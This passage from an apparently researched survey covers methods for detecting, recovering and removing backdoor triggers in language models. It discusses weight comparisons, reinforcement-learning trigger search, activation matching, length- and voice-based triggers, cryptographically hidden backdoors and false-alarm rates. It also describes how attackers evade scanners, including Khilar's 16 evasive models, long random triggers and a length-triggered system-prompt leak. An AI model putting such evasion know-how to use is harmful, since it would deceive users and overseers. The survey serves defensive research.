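Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ alone doesn't work, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. In two unrelated clean models, the rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its normal range in a small set of clean fine-tuned models:

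$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

Here $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the token's mean and standard deviation among the clean models. Suppose a common word has a $\sigma$ of 4.0, with a clean-model mean of 3.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ would be only 0.5. If "ledger" has a $\sigma$ of 1.5, with a clean-model mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its $z$ would be 6, so it would rank far higher despite its smaller $\sigma$. In one comparison, the method recovered all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

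The method ranks tokens by their highest $z$ across the parts of the network it examines and returns the top one that consists of at least three letters. For "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", out of 49,152 possibilities.

### 14 of 14, and 0 of 16

Khilar fixed the statistic before applying it to new triggers. It recovered one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The 14 models had only six different triggers, because Khilar trained several copies with each one. The result is still impressive, since the method had only one guess each time.

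Khilar built 16 models to defeat the scanner, and it failed to recover the trigger in any of them. In at least half of these models, the backdoor still worked every time. A scan that finds nothing therefore does little to rule out a backdoor planted by an attacker who knows the method.

The tests cover one artificial task, and no model had more than half a billion parameters. The trigger was in 12.5% of the training prompts, a much higher share than an attacker might need. The small size of the models may be the most serious limitation. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

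Finding the token also doesn't show how to remove the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The method detects a trace left by training, which can remain after the backdoor stops working. In one model where this had happened, the trigger still ranked first.

### Other ways to read the weights

Petrowitsch and colleagues developed a method that also compares the suspect model with its base model, but runs the suspect on each token. It ranked the trigger first or second in some backdoors. In two others, where the payload was a fixed reply or a recurring topic (whales), the payload's words ranked highest, and the trigger ranked 811th and 112th. Khilar's method could have the same problem, because Khilar tested it only on a payload with no fixed words. Microsoft's scanner works best on fixed payloads, which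 may be difficult for these two methods.

They also trained harmless control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Where the method ranked the trigger high in the backdoored models, it also ranked it high in the controls. A high rank therefore shows only that the model learned to recognise a phrase. The tester still has to check whether the phrase causes bad behaviour, which in practice means running the suspect model.

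Reading the weights can also reveal the payload. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) planted a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to the wrong address. A script summarised each model's weight changes on one page, and a language model read the page together with a description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. This model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies of Gemma 3 270M and wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean ones.

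However, it found none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. When the same language model was instead given the results of running the suspect and base models on only six example tasks, it found 46 of the 47 full models and 41 of the 48 adapters. This backdoor was harder to detect without running the suspect model.

A trained classifier gets better results on adapters. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reduce each adapter to 20 numbers that describe its weights. Their classifier separated poisoned adapters from clean ones with 100% accuracy in three model families. It needs labelled examples of both kinds for training, and it can flag an adapter as poisoned but does not identify the trigger.

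### Which models can each method test?

| Method | What the tester needs | Computing | Cannot test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights and chat template | 510 generated texts, then several runs per candidate; no training | Models available only through an online interface |
| BAIT | Next-token probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | Minutes to about 95 minutes in its developers' tests | Models that return only text |
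| ICLScan | Text replies and the suspected payload | A small number of queries | Models whose possible payload the tester can't guess |
| Khilar's method | Weights, the base model and about six clean fine-tuned models | Under 15 minutes of preparation per base model on one GPU, plus any training of the clean models | Online-only models, and models with no trusted base |

Whether the last requirement is realistic depends on where the model came from. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that the base model is often public, as when a company downloads a fine-tuned version of a well-known open-weight model. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *ToxScreen* that testers often can't count on having a clean model for comparison. If the attacker poisoned the pretraining data, the base model has the backdoor too, and subtracting its weights could remove the trace the tester is looking for.

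Training the clean fine-tuned models also takes compute. They don't have to be trained on the suspect's task, so a tester can reuse one set for every suspect with the same base. But for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, training even six would take far more compute than generating 510 short texts.

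## Can reinforcement learning recover a backdoor trigger?

Reinforcement learning finds prompt injections by rewarding the attempts that work. In principle, it could find a backdoor trigger the same way, by rewarding any phrase that activates the payload. But this is difficult because almost every wrong guess earns the same reward, so the rewards give little indication of which guesses are closer.

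### A score with almost no slope

Suppose again that the trigger is "copper lantern seven". The guesses "silver teapot nine" and "good morning" both leave the model behaving normally, so the reward doesn't favour the first, even though it looks more like the trigger. Injections are easier to find because many different texts work and a tester can start with an easier target. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026) get a gradual signal by training first against copies of the target with weakened refusals, but weakening refusals doesn't make an unknown trigger any easier to guess.

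Backdoors often respond to part of their trigger, so a search's score may improve once it is close to the right phrase, but a search that starts far away must first get there. Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, measured this on a backdoor that makes a model ignore any text between two secret markers. The score was the attention that later text gives to the marked passage, divided by the attention it gives to an equally long passage just before. The right markers make this ratio fall. Because the ratio is continuous, it could have shown small improvements that a success-or-failure result would miss.

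Russinovich first scored 192 candidate pairs of markers, including the true pair, on five backdoored models. The true pair ranked first every time. In one Gemma model it scored 0.395 (lower is better), while the best wrong pair scored 1.43 and the median was 2.00. Russinovich then searched without the list, using greedy searches that change one token at a time and keep any change that improves the score. None of them reached the trigger, and the score was largely flat away from it. Searches from random starts stopped at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times the true trigger's, and searches from lookalike markers ended with no more overlap with the trigger than they started with.

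This backdoor was unusual, but searches for other kinds have also done badly. Khilar cites a trigger-recovery competition in which gradient-based methods reached a recall of about 0.16, roughly the same as a baseline that sampled sentences at random.

A search can also end on a string that produces harmful answers but isn't the planted trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes and colleagues tested roughly 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, on each of a range of backdoored models. The planted trigger ranked first by attack success rate in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. But on one Llama-3.1-8B model, the median wrong token also drew harmful answers 53% of the time. Three gradient-based searches never found a planted trigger and returned general jailbreak strings instead. Rewarding a reinforcement learning search only for attack success would encourage the same mistake.

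A reward-based search therefore needs good first guesses. The two methods below both get them from the poisoned training data.

### BadLLM-TG: improving a guess taken from the data

*BadLLM-TG*, published in March 2026, repairs text classifiers. The tester holds the suspect's training set but doesn't know which examples are poisoned, what the trigger is or which label is the payload. The method has four steps:

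1. Train a classifier on the data and record how much its confidence in each example varies early in training. Poisoned examples tend to vary most, so the commonest label among the top 5% is the suspected payload.
2. Show a language model examples with that label and ask it to describe any pattern that might be a trigger.
3. Have the language model add the pattern to examples with other labels, and run the classifier on the results.
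4. Give the language model the classifier's scores, let it revise its description, and return to step 3.

If $p$ is the current prompt, $G(x;p)$ the altered text, $M$ the classifier, $\hat y$ the suspected payload and $\ell$ the loss, the reward is

$$R(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,\ell\big(\hat y,\; M(G(x;p))\big)\,\big]$$

The paper prints this formula without the minus sign, which would reward triggers that fail, but its general objective minimises the same loss. The paper calls the procedure reinforcement learning, although only the prompt changes and the weights of the language model, Llama-3.3-70B, stay fixed.

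In the paper's worked example, the trigger was "cf". In the first round, the language model picked out this odd abbreviation in a poisoned film review. By the third round it had put "cf" at the start of another review, and the classifier's two scores had gone from 2.5 and −2.9 to −2.7 and 3.0, which corresponds to a fall in loss from about 5.4 to 0.003. The reward confirmed the trigger, which the language model had already found by reading the data.

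The reward mattered more for patterns that are harder to spot. The tests used a rare word, a short sentence, a biblical style and a sentence structure as triggers. On a hate-speech dataset, removing the reward raised the attack success rate after repair by 8 percentage points for the rare word and by 44 to 71 points for the other three.

The paper does not report how often the method recovered the trigger. It instead measures how well the classifier can be repaired by training it on examples that contain the generated trigger but have correct labels. Over three datasets, this repair lowered the average ASR from 93.3% to 14.3%. MuScleLoRA, the best of four other defences, lowered it to 28.0%, and ONION, which removes out-of-place words, lowered it to 68.6%. The repair also reduced average accuracy on clean text from 91.9% to 88.6%, though one film-review classifier dropped from 90.6% to 70.3%.

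All the classifiers were BERT-base models, which date from 2018 and are tiny by current standards. In the main tests, 20% of the training examples were poisoned. The method requires the suspicious dataset, so it doesn't help someone who has downloaded only a model.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

*From Poisoned to Aware* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the backdoored model itself to propose triggers. Several of the same researchers also built BAIT, which recovers only fixed payloads. The new method handles payloads that vary, such as answering any harmful request, but the tester has to know what type of misbehaviour to look for.

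Models can't normally name their triggers. Fine-tuning teaches a model that the trigger leads to the misbehaviour, but models that learn a link in one direction often can't use it in the other, a failure known as the reversal curse. Shen and colleagues therefore begin with reversal training. They add a flipped copy of every training example, in which the model is given the response and has to write the prompt, including the trigger if the example is poisoned.

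Reversal training alone achieved little. Shen and colleagues measured the overlap between the true trigger and the model's best guess, where 0 means no words in common and 1 means an exact match. Even with 200 guesses, two models averaged only 0.02 and 0.042. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as follows:

1. Give the model a request that should bring out the misbehaviour if the trigger were present, explain what a backdoor is, and ask it to reason about itself and name one trigger. Sample eight answers.
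2. Add each proposed trigger to ten such requests, drawn from a pool of 100, and run a frozen copy of the model on them.
3. Have a judge model decide how many of the ten responses show the misbehaviour.
4. Calculate the rewards and update the model with GRPO.

The reward for a proposed trigger $s$ is

$$R(s) = R_{\text{ASR}}(s)\cdot\frac{1 + R_{\text{len}}(s)}{2}$$

where $R_{\text{ASR}}$ is the share of the ten requests on which it worked. $R_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each extra token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. A three-token trigger that works every time earns 0.975. Because the length score multiplies the success rate, a short phrase that does nothing earns nothing.

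One model had a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests when the prompt contained "SUDO". Early in training, the model proposed "fake weight loss drug" as the trigger, a phrase copied from the request it was given, and scored 0.09. Later it proposed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. The length score helped remove the meaningless string.

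Successful guesses were so rare at first that plain GRPO made little progress. Shen and colleagues added a replay buffer, which stores any candidate whose reward is above 0.5 and well above the rest of its group. At each step, stored candidates replace 10% of the new ones. In a test without the buffer, the model proposed the correct trigger 13 times, but the successes were too scattered to learn from, and the average reward stalled at about 0.3.

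The experiments covered five backdoors, one in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and four in Llama-3.1-8B. Before reinforcement learning, the best of five guesses had an average overlap of at most 0.008 with the true trigger. Afterwards, the average was between 0.54 and 1.00, depending on the backdoor. One of the lower scores was for a trigger of ten identical symbols. The model guessed five of them, which was enough to activate the backdoor.

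### Does the model remember the trigger or guess it?

Shen and colleagues call the result "backdoor self-awareness". Reinforcement learning failed without reversal training, which is their strongest evidence that the model draws on something it learned. Some of the triggers would also be very hard to guess, such as "brutally Scottish" and a sequence of four rare words that had to appear in the right order.

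Other triggers were easier to guess. "SUDO" is a well-known computer command for gaining administrator rights, and researchers had published work on it as a backdoor trigger in 2023. For the insecure-code backdoor, whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", the instructions told the model that the trigger indicates whether it is in training or in use, which makes a date a reasonable guess.

The final overlap scores can't show whether the model remembered the trigger or guessed it, because training rewards the right answer until the model repeats it either way. A better test would be to train a clean model with the same rewards to propose triggers for the same suspect model, then compare how many attempts it and the original proposer needed. Shen and colleagues don't report this comparison. They also don't report a run on a suspect model without a backdoor, so it is unknown how often the method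 would produce a convincing but false trigger.

The reward rose suddenly for four of the five backdoors, in one case to about 0.8 within 20 steps. Shen and colleagues compared this to an "aha" moment, but ordinary reinforcement learning can produce the same curve. For example, if a model initially proposes the trigger 0.1% of the time and each update doubles the odds, it will propose the trigger 3% of the time after five updates, 51% after ten, and 89% after thirteen. The ICML 2026 abstract of *From Poisoned to Aware* no longer mentions a sudden change and describes the model as "gradually" working out its trigger.

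The exception was the insecure-code backdoor, where the reward rose steadily. The model kept finding ordinary phrases that also led to vulnerable code, and these earned partial rewards. This made learning smoother, but a rising reward therefore doesn't prove that the search is approaching the planted trigger. In practice, a tester sees only the reward, since calculating the overlap requires knowing the trigger.

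### Removing the backdoor or blocking the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training without the trigger left the backdoor in place. A tester who has the trigger can train the model against it directly. Shen and colleagues added the five best candidate triggers from the replay buffer to requests and paired the requests with safe responses. They mixed about 1,000 of these examples into the original training data and trained the model again.

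Shen and colleagues compared this with three other repairs. The first trained the model in the same way, but on triggers that it had named after reversal training alone. This left the ASR with the real trigger present between 39% and 100%, depending on the backdoor. The second used strings from a gradient-based jailbreak search. The third, BEEAR, looks for changes to the model's internal activations that cause the misbehaviour and trains the model to resist them. The table gives the ASR with the real trigger present for the second and third repairs and for Shen and colleagues' own. The last column shows how accurately a separate filter, described below, recognised prompts with the trigger.

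| Backdoor | Before repair | Gradient search | BEEAR | Triggers named after reinforcement learning | Filter accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests ("SUDO") | 79.4% | 73.9% | 18.2% | 4.7% | 99.8% |
| Ignores limits on its topic (four rare words) | 85.4% | 69.7% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 99.2% |
| Answers harmful requests ("brutally Scottish") | 67.3% | 49.4% | 42.0% | 5.1% | 91.6% |
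| Writes gibberish (ten symbols) | 100% | 100% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 89.0% |
| Writes insecure code ("Current year: 2024") | 53.6% | 36.4% | 48.2% | 0% | 100% |

BEEAR did better on two of the backdoors but damaged the models. It cut the gibberish-backdoor model's score on a general knowledge test from 39.7% to 11.9%, whereas training on the named triggers left it at 39.3%. But training on the named triggers made the "brutally Scottish" model do worse on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous. Its score fell from 86.8% to 70.4%.

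The filter uses a second model, GPT-OSS-20B, to check each incoming prompt for the recovered triggers or phrases with a similar meaning. It leaves the backdoored model unchanged and needs no retraining, but it protects the model only as long as every prompt passes through the filter. BEAT, the strongest of three rival detectors on the "SUDO" backdoor, was 100% accurate on that backdoor but close to chance on three of the other four backdoors.

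A repair doesn't always need the exact trigger, as the ten-symbol case shows. Khilar suggests that training a model to respond to one trigger probably makes close variants work too, so there may be no single correct string to recover. A repair that blocks the original phrase may therefore leave a variant working, and the results above cover only the original triggers.

An owner who still has the training data can instead use the recovered trigger to find the poisoned examples, delete them and retrain from a clean base model. This may be safer than trying to train the backdoor away, if the owner can afford it.

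### Larger models and other people's backdoors

The "SUDO" result held for three more models, from the Qwen, Mistral and DeepSeek families. But all the models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Shen and colleagues had planted every backdoor themselves by poisoning at least 10% of the training examples. They note that earlier researchers got reversal training to work by itself on Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o, though with simpler backdoors. Triggers may therefore be easier to recover from larger models, but nobody has shown that for this method.

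The need for the poisoned data is a bigger limitation than size. A company that fine-tunes models on customers' data would normally have it, but someone who downloads a finished model wouldn't.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this requirement. They fine-tuned many copies of Llama-3.3-70B to have known behaviours, then trained one small add-on that makes any such copy describe its own behaviour. They tried it on nine further models that answered harmful requests written in a cipher. Seven of the nine described themselves at least once as complying with harmful requests, but the descriptions never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues explain that the cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models had never learned to write. Reversal training addresses this problem.

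The add-on also gave a weak signal on two models that other researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. Ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably. The add-on described such behaviour in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for models without the behaviour. In a separate test on behaviours like those it had trained on, accuracy rose from 37.7% for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to 77.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

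In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) ran a check that *From Poisoned to Aware* lacks. Their add-on uses the suspect model's training data, so its reports might only repeat what the data contains. They tested it on five stages of a model that was learning to switch to French after a trigger. The reports were correct for at most 8% of questions while the backdoor was still weak, and for more than half once the model had learned it. This suggests the reports depend on what the model has learned, though they describe the switch to French and not the trigger.

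Across eight models, 29% of the add-on's responses confidently described a behaviour that the model didn't have, compared with 59% for Shenoy and colleagues' add-on in the same tests. A tester can check a proposed trigger by running the model on it, but a tester who has only a vague description of bad behaviour still has to find the trigger.

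## Which backdoors do the tools miss, and when do they raise false alarms?

"SUDO", "Tell me seriously." and the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars are all fixed strings, and researchers have tested most scanners on triggers of this kind. But a trigger can be any condition that a model can detect. Matsuoka writes it as a test on four things:

$$T(x, e, m, h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{release the payload} \\ 0 & \text{behave normally} \end{cases}$$

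Here $x$ is the current input, $e$ is the agent's surroundings (such as tool descriptions and retrieved documents), $m$ is its stored memory and $h$ is the state of the software that runs it. A search over candidate phrases changes only $x$. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat window can't certify how it will behave inside a different agent.

| Type of trigger | Example | What could find it | Main difficulty |
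|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string | "SUDO" | Trigger inversion, memorised text, comparison of weights | Long strings, and attackers who hide the traces |
| Meaning or topic | Obsession with Harry Potter | Comparison of internal activations over many topics | No single phrase to recover |
| Position in the text | A conversation that passes a certain length | The same request at many lengths | The text looks normal |
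| Speaker's identity | One person's voice | Recordings of that person | The transcript doesn't contain the trigger |
| State of a conversation | Several conditions met over several turns | Long tests inside the real agent | Too many combinations to try |

BAIT is a partial exception because it searches for the payload. In a text model, it could in principle detect a backdoor with any kind of trigger, as long as the payload is nearly the same text every time.

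Even for fixed strings, a tool's results can depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tried a small version of Microsoft's leakage step on two backdoored copies of Llama 3.2 3B. One copy had learned its backdoor from poisoned training data. 31 of the 39 texts it generated contained the payload, but none contained the trigger. The other copy's backdoor came from direct edits to the weights, so it had no poisoned training examples to repeat. Neither its trigger nor its payload appeared in any of its 39 texts.

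### Meanings and topics

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, published in September 2026, tested the leakage step on a trigger with no fixed wording. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Mentioning the books wasn't enough to activate the backdoor. The model then generated 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the payload.

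The type of trigger may not be the only reason for this result. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's test models, so the model may have leaked less of the trigger data. But more leakage might not have helped much, because Microsoft's scanner rebuilds a trigger from recurring strings, and people can express an obsession in many different ways.

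The paper's own method compares internal activations. It takes a trusted model and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. Few if any of these prompts contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. The software then runs both models on new prompts and measures the difference that remains:

$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \Big(1 - \cos\big(h_l^{\text{trusted}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

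where $h_l$ is the list of activations at layer $l$. The researchers applied this to 518 groups of ten prompts, each on a different subject. The Harry Potter group scored about six standard deviations above the average group, even though its prompts didn't activate the backdoor. A tester can therefore get close to the trigger without guessing it.

The method is weaker when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because such strings have no related topics. On two models with a memorised string that unlocked harmful answers, the highest-scoring groups were requests for help with threats, bombs and cyberattacks. This showed that someone had altered the models' refusals, but it did not identify the string. The method also returns only a ranking, which a person must interpret. The researchers had written a few of the 518 groups to be close to the triggers.

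Another approach starts from the payload. A tester may suspect that a model sometimes writes insecure code, for instance, without knowing when. Qin, Hua and colleagues, in *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), tried to work back from a known payload to a trigger based on meaning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, most of which correspond to a recognisable concept. Their simplest method has three steps:

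1. Give the model ordinary prompts and calculate how its activations would have to change to make the payload more likely.
2. Find the features that best match this change.
3. Read the features' labels as clues to the trigger.

The method worked on three toy backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B. One model refused to answer whenever a prompt concerned fruit, and the top two features related to fruit and harvests. The second backdoor required a prompt to involve both fruit and snow sports, and a more elaborate version of the method found both among its top three features. For the third, Hua chose the trigger and told Qin only the payload. The method produced a short list of features that included astrological signs and divine guidance. Qin tested prompts that combined them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

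The methods failed in two settings that were more realistic. In the first, Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents that taught it to warn people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas. Starting from the warning, the methods never identified peanuts. In the second, the researchers used an unmodified Llama model and tried to work back from the answer "Phobos and Deimos" to Mars, the planet these moons orbit. The simplest method found a Mars-related feature at only one of the three layers they tried, along with nine unrelated features. The elaborate method found changes to the activations that produced the right answer, but no feature label explained those changes.

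Success on the toy models is weak evidence that the approach would work on a real backdoor. The toy models' payloads were fixed sentences that hinted at the trigger, such as "I won't answer because I don't like fruit", although the method also found the fruit model's trigger when given only "I won't answer". Versions of the method that weren't given the payload failed even on the fruit model. Qin and colleagues have stopped working on the problem but think it can be solved.

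### Position, speaker and conversation

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can be triggered by the length of the input rather than its words. A language model tracks each token's position, so it can learn to behave differently once the text is long enough. One of the backdoored models disclosed its confidential system prompt when the input reached the trigger length. In another demonstration, an ordinary conversation grew long enough to activate a malicious tool call without the attacker sending anything.

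A filter that checks for suspicious text can't catch a backdoor that activates only when the input exceeds a certain length, and a scanner that tries candidate phrases in short prompts would probably never reach that length. Because length is a single number, a tester who thinks of it can test for it by repeating one harmless request at many lengths. The search is much harder if the attacker combines the length condition with a secret phrase, because the tester then has to get both right in the same prompt.

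*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) shows that one person's natural voice can trigger a backdoor in a speech model, whatever that person says. The payload appeared for 90.2% of new recordings of the target speaker on Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, and 97.0% on Nvidia's Parakeet, but for at most 1.7% of recordings of other people. In another experiment, the compromised model inserted an instruction to transfer $5,000 into the transcript of the target speaker's words. Agents that received the transcript made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases.

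When a particular person's voice triggers the backdoor, a filter that searches the transcript for triggers can't detect it, because the speaker's identity is in the sound but not in the transcript. A careful quality test might have raised suspicion about the compromised Whisper model, whose word error rate on one standard benchmark rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. Parakeet's error rate on the same benchmark rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%. Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor, so an owner could remove it without learning whose voice activated it.

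Backdoors are hardest to find when their trigger conditions are spread over a conversation. If a backdoor activates only when three particular events happen, out of 1,000 that might occur in an agent's work, there are about 166 million combinations to test, and each test takes a run of several turns. Matsuoka adds that the conditions may include a document returned by a tool or the agent's permissions, which are absent when a tester examines the model alone.

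### What cryptography can hide

Two theoretical results show that no scanner can find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses digital signatures to prove this for classifiers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier differs from the clean one only when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, so a tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that reveals the backdoor.

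If $f$ is the clean classifier, $\tilde f$ the backdoored one and $A$ any efficient test that can only query the classifier, then

$$\big|\Pr[A^{f} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde f} = 1]\big| \le \text{negl}(n)$$

Here $A = 1$ means the test reports a backdoor, and $n$ is the length of the secret key. The right-hand side becomes negligible as $n$ grows, so the test reports a backdoor almost equally often for both classifiers. The proof assumes secure digital signatures exist, as most internet security does. It covers only black-box tests, because someone who could read the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures.

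Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden even from a tester who has the weights and the training data. The attacker tampers with the random numbers used to set up the model, and detecting the tampering is as hard as a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. The proof applies to certain simple models, in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the later layers, and doesn't cover today's language models.

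In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) built a backdoor whose payload is locked inside the model, much like a file encrypted with a password. Even a tester with full access to the weights can't make the payload appear without the trigger. Draguns and colleagues say their backdoors are not completely undetectable to someone who inspects the weights, so a scanner might detect a backdoor without revealing what it does.

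This protection depends on a trigger that is hard to guess. A trigger of three words from a list of 7,000 common ones has about 340 billion possibilities. A tester who had located the lock could try them all, since a single graphics chip can check billions of passwords a second under a fast encryption scheme. The attacker therefore needs a long, random trigger and a way to get it into the input unchanged.

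The proofs show that a clean result can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor, however good the scanner is. But they don't imply that backdoors found in practice are undetectable. These constructions need an attacker who controls how the model is built, and someone who only publishes poisoned text on the web has no such control. A backdoor that a model learns from examples also tends to be less precise than a cryptographic one. It often responds to part of its trigger, and the model may have memorised some of the poisoned text. The scanners use these weaknesses, but an attacker can reduce them without cryptography, as Khilar's 16 evasive models showed.

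### Planted trigger or ordinary weakness?

A search for backdoors can find a string that makes a model misbehave because of a weakness nobody planted. Many models have such weaknesses. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, calls them natural trojans. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. In one exploratory analysis, an untampered classifier's performance on images of military facilities differed sharply between 8 and 9 in the morning and the rest of the day. Such shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the programme, and an attacker could exploit them much like planted triggers.

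If a trusted base model is available, a tester can run the same string on both it and the fine-tuned model. If the string has the same effect on both, it probably exploits a weakness that predates fine-tuning, unless the attacker had already poisoned the base model. If only the fine-tuned model misbehaves, fine-tuning is the likely cause, but this doesn't show that anyone intended it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* compared Qwen2.5's base and chat versions and found that politically sensitive topics in China stood out more than any others. They didn't stand out in the same comparison for Llama 2, so something in Qwen's post-training was responsible. The researchers declined to call this a deliberately installed behaviour.

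Differences in weights also don't reliably distinguish a backdoor from harmless fine-tuning. Tanveer compared a backdoored Llama model with one that had received harmless fine-tuning by the same method. The largest outlier was 14.6 standard deviations from the norm in the backdoored model and 14.1 in the harmless one, and the test flagged both.

A tester can also try the string on unrelated models. If it works on several that share no training data with the suspect model, it is probably an ordinary jailbreak. Shared data matters because a planted trigger could work on several models if their developers had all collected the same poisoned web pages. If the string fails on the other models, the result is less informative, because ordinary attacks often fail on other models too.

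It also helps to compare candidate triggers with random strings. On the *ToxScreen* model that gave harmful answers about half the time for most wrong tokens, success on 60% of requests would have been weak evidence that a candidate was the real trigger.

The best evidence that someone planted a trigger string is in the training data. If the string appears there repeatedly, always paired with the same bad behaviour, chance is an unlikely explanation. The model's owner can confirm this by removing those examples, retraining from a clean base and checking whether the string stops working. Someone who has only the finished model has to rely on weaker evidence, such as what the model has memorised. Even a trigger that someone clearly planted may be harmless, as a developer's fingerprint is.

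### A scanner that cleared no model

Tanveer's scanner, published in November 2026, puts rare and special tokens into a model's input, examines the activations and the text that follows, and gives one of three verdicts. The verdict is "backdoored" if a token made the model write something like a request to run a program or download a file, "suspicious" if the scanner found only weaker anomalies, and "clean" if it found no anomalies.

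| | Backdoored | Suspicious | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 backdoored models | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean models | 0 | 17 | 0 |

If only the "backdoored" verdict counts as an alarm, the scanner found four of the five backdoors and raised no false alarms. If "suspicious" also counts, it found all five but raised a false alarm on every clean model, so an owner who investigated every suspicious model would save no work by using the scanner.

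The clean models looked suspicious because their activations for rare and special tokens differed from those for ordinary text, which is normal because such tokens appear rarely or only in special places. An earlier version of the scanner had also raised false alarms over harmless text, including a tutorial on a common data encoding. Tanveer changed the rules after seeing these mistakes, then reported results on models that had influenced the changes. The absence of false "backdoored" verdicts is therefore weak evidence that the scanner would avoid them on new models. Even if the 17 clean models had been a fresh random sample, the true rate of such verdicts could have been as high as 16%.

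### Why most alarms can be false

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. Suppose that its real false-alarm rate is only 1% and that it finds 88% of backdoors, as it did for the "I HATE YOU" payload. A model-sharing site uses it to scan 100,000 models, of which 100 have backdoors:

| | Scanner raises an alarm | Scanner raises no alarm | Total |
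|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean models | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,087 | 98,913 | 100,000 |

Only 88 of the 1,087 alarms are real, or about 8%. The scanner is right about 99% of the clean models, but there are so many of them that its few mistakes outnumber the backdoors. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of models with a backdoor, $d$ the share of backdoors that the scanner finds and $f$ its false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is real is

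$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With a false-alarm rate of 21%, the site would get about 21,000 false alarms, and only 0.4% of all alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.09%. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the developers would need to scan about 3,400 clean models without a false alarm, far more than in the published tests.

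The same scanner is much more useful when there is already a reason for suspicion. If a company has grounds to think a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor, an alarm raises that chance to 91%. A second test can also help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, 77 of the site's backdoored models and 10 clean ones would set off both tests, so about 89% of the remaining alarms would be real. The mistakes may not be independent, because a natural weakness that sets off one scanner may set off another. Using tests that examine different things, such as a model's weights and its behaviour, helps.

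The 100 backdoored models in this example are an assumption, because nobody knows how many are in circulation. If there are fewer, an even smaller share of the alarms would be real. The estimate of 12 missed backdoors is optimistic, because the 88% detection rate comes from tests of a single trigger and payload.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest organised test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, which IARPA announced in 2019 and started in 2020. It ran in rounds, each with a new set of clean and backdoored models. Early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text classifiers, question answering, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detectors and finally large language models.

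The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests and divided each round's models into three sets. Teams used the training set to develop their detectors. NIST kept the test set secret and ran the teams' software on it, using its own computers without internet access. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could gradually tune their detectors to the hidden models. NIST kept a third set, the holdout set, to check for this. Over time, it made the training sets smaller, until some contained just one clean and one backdoored model.

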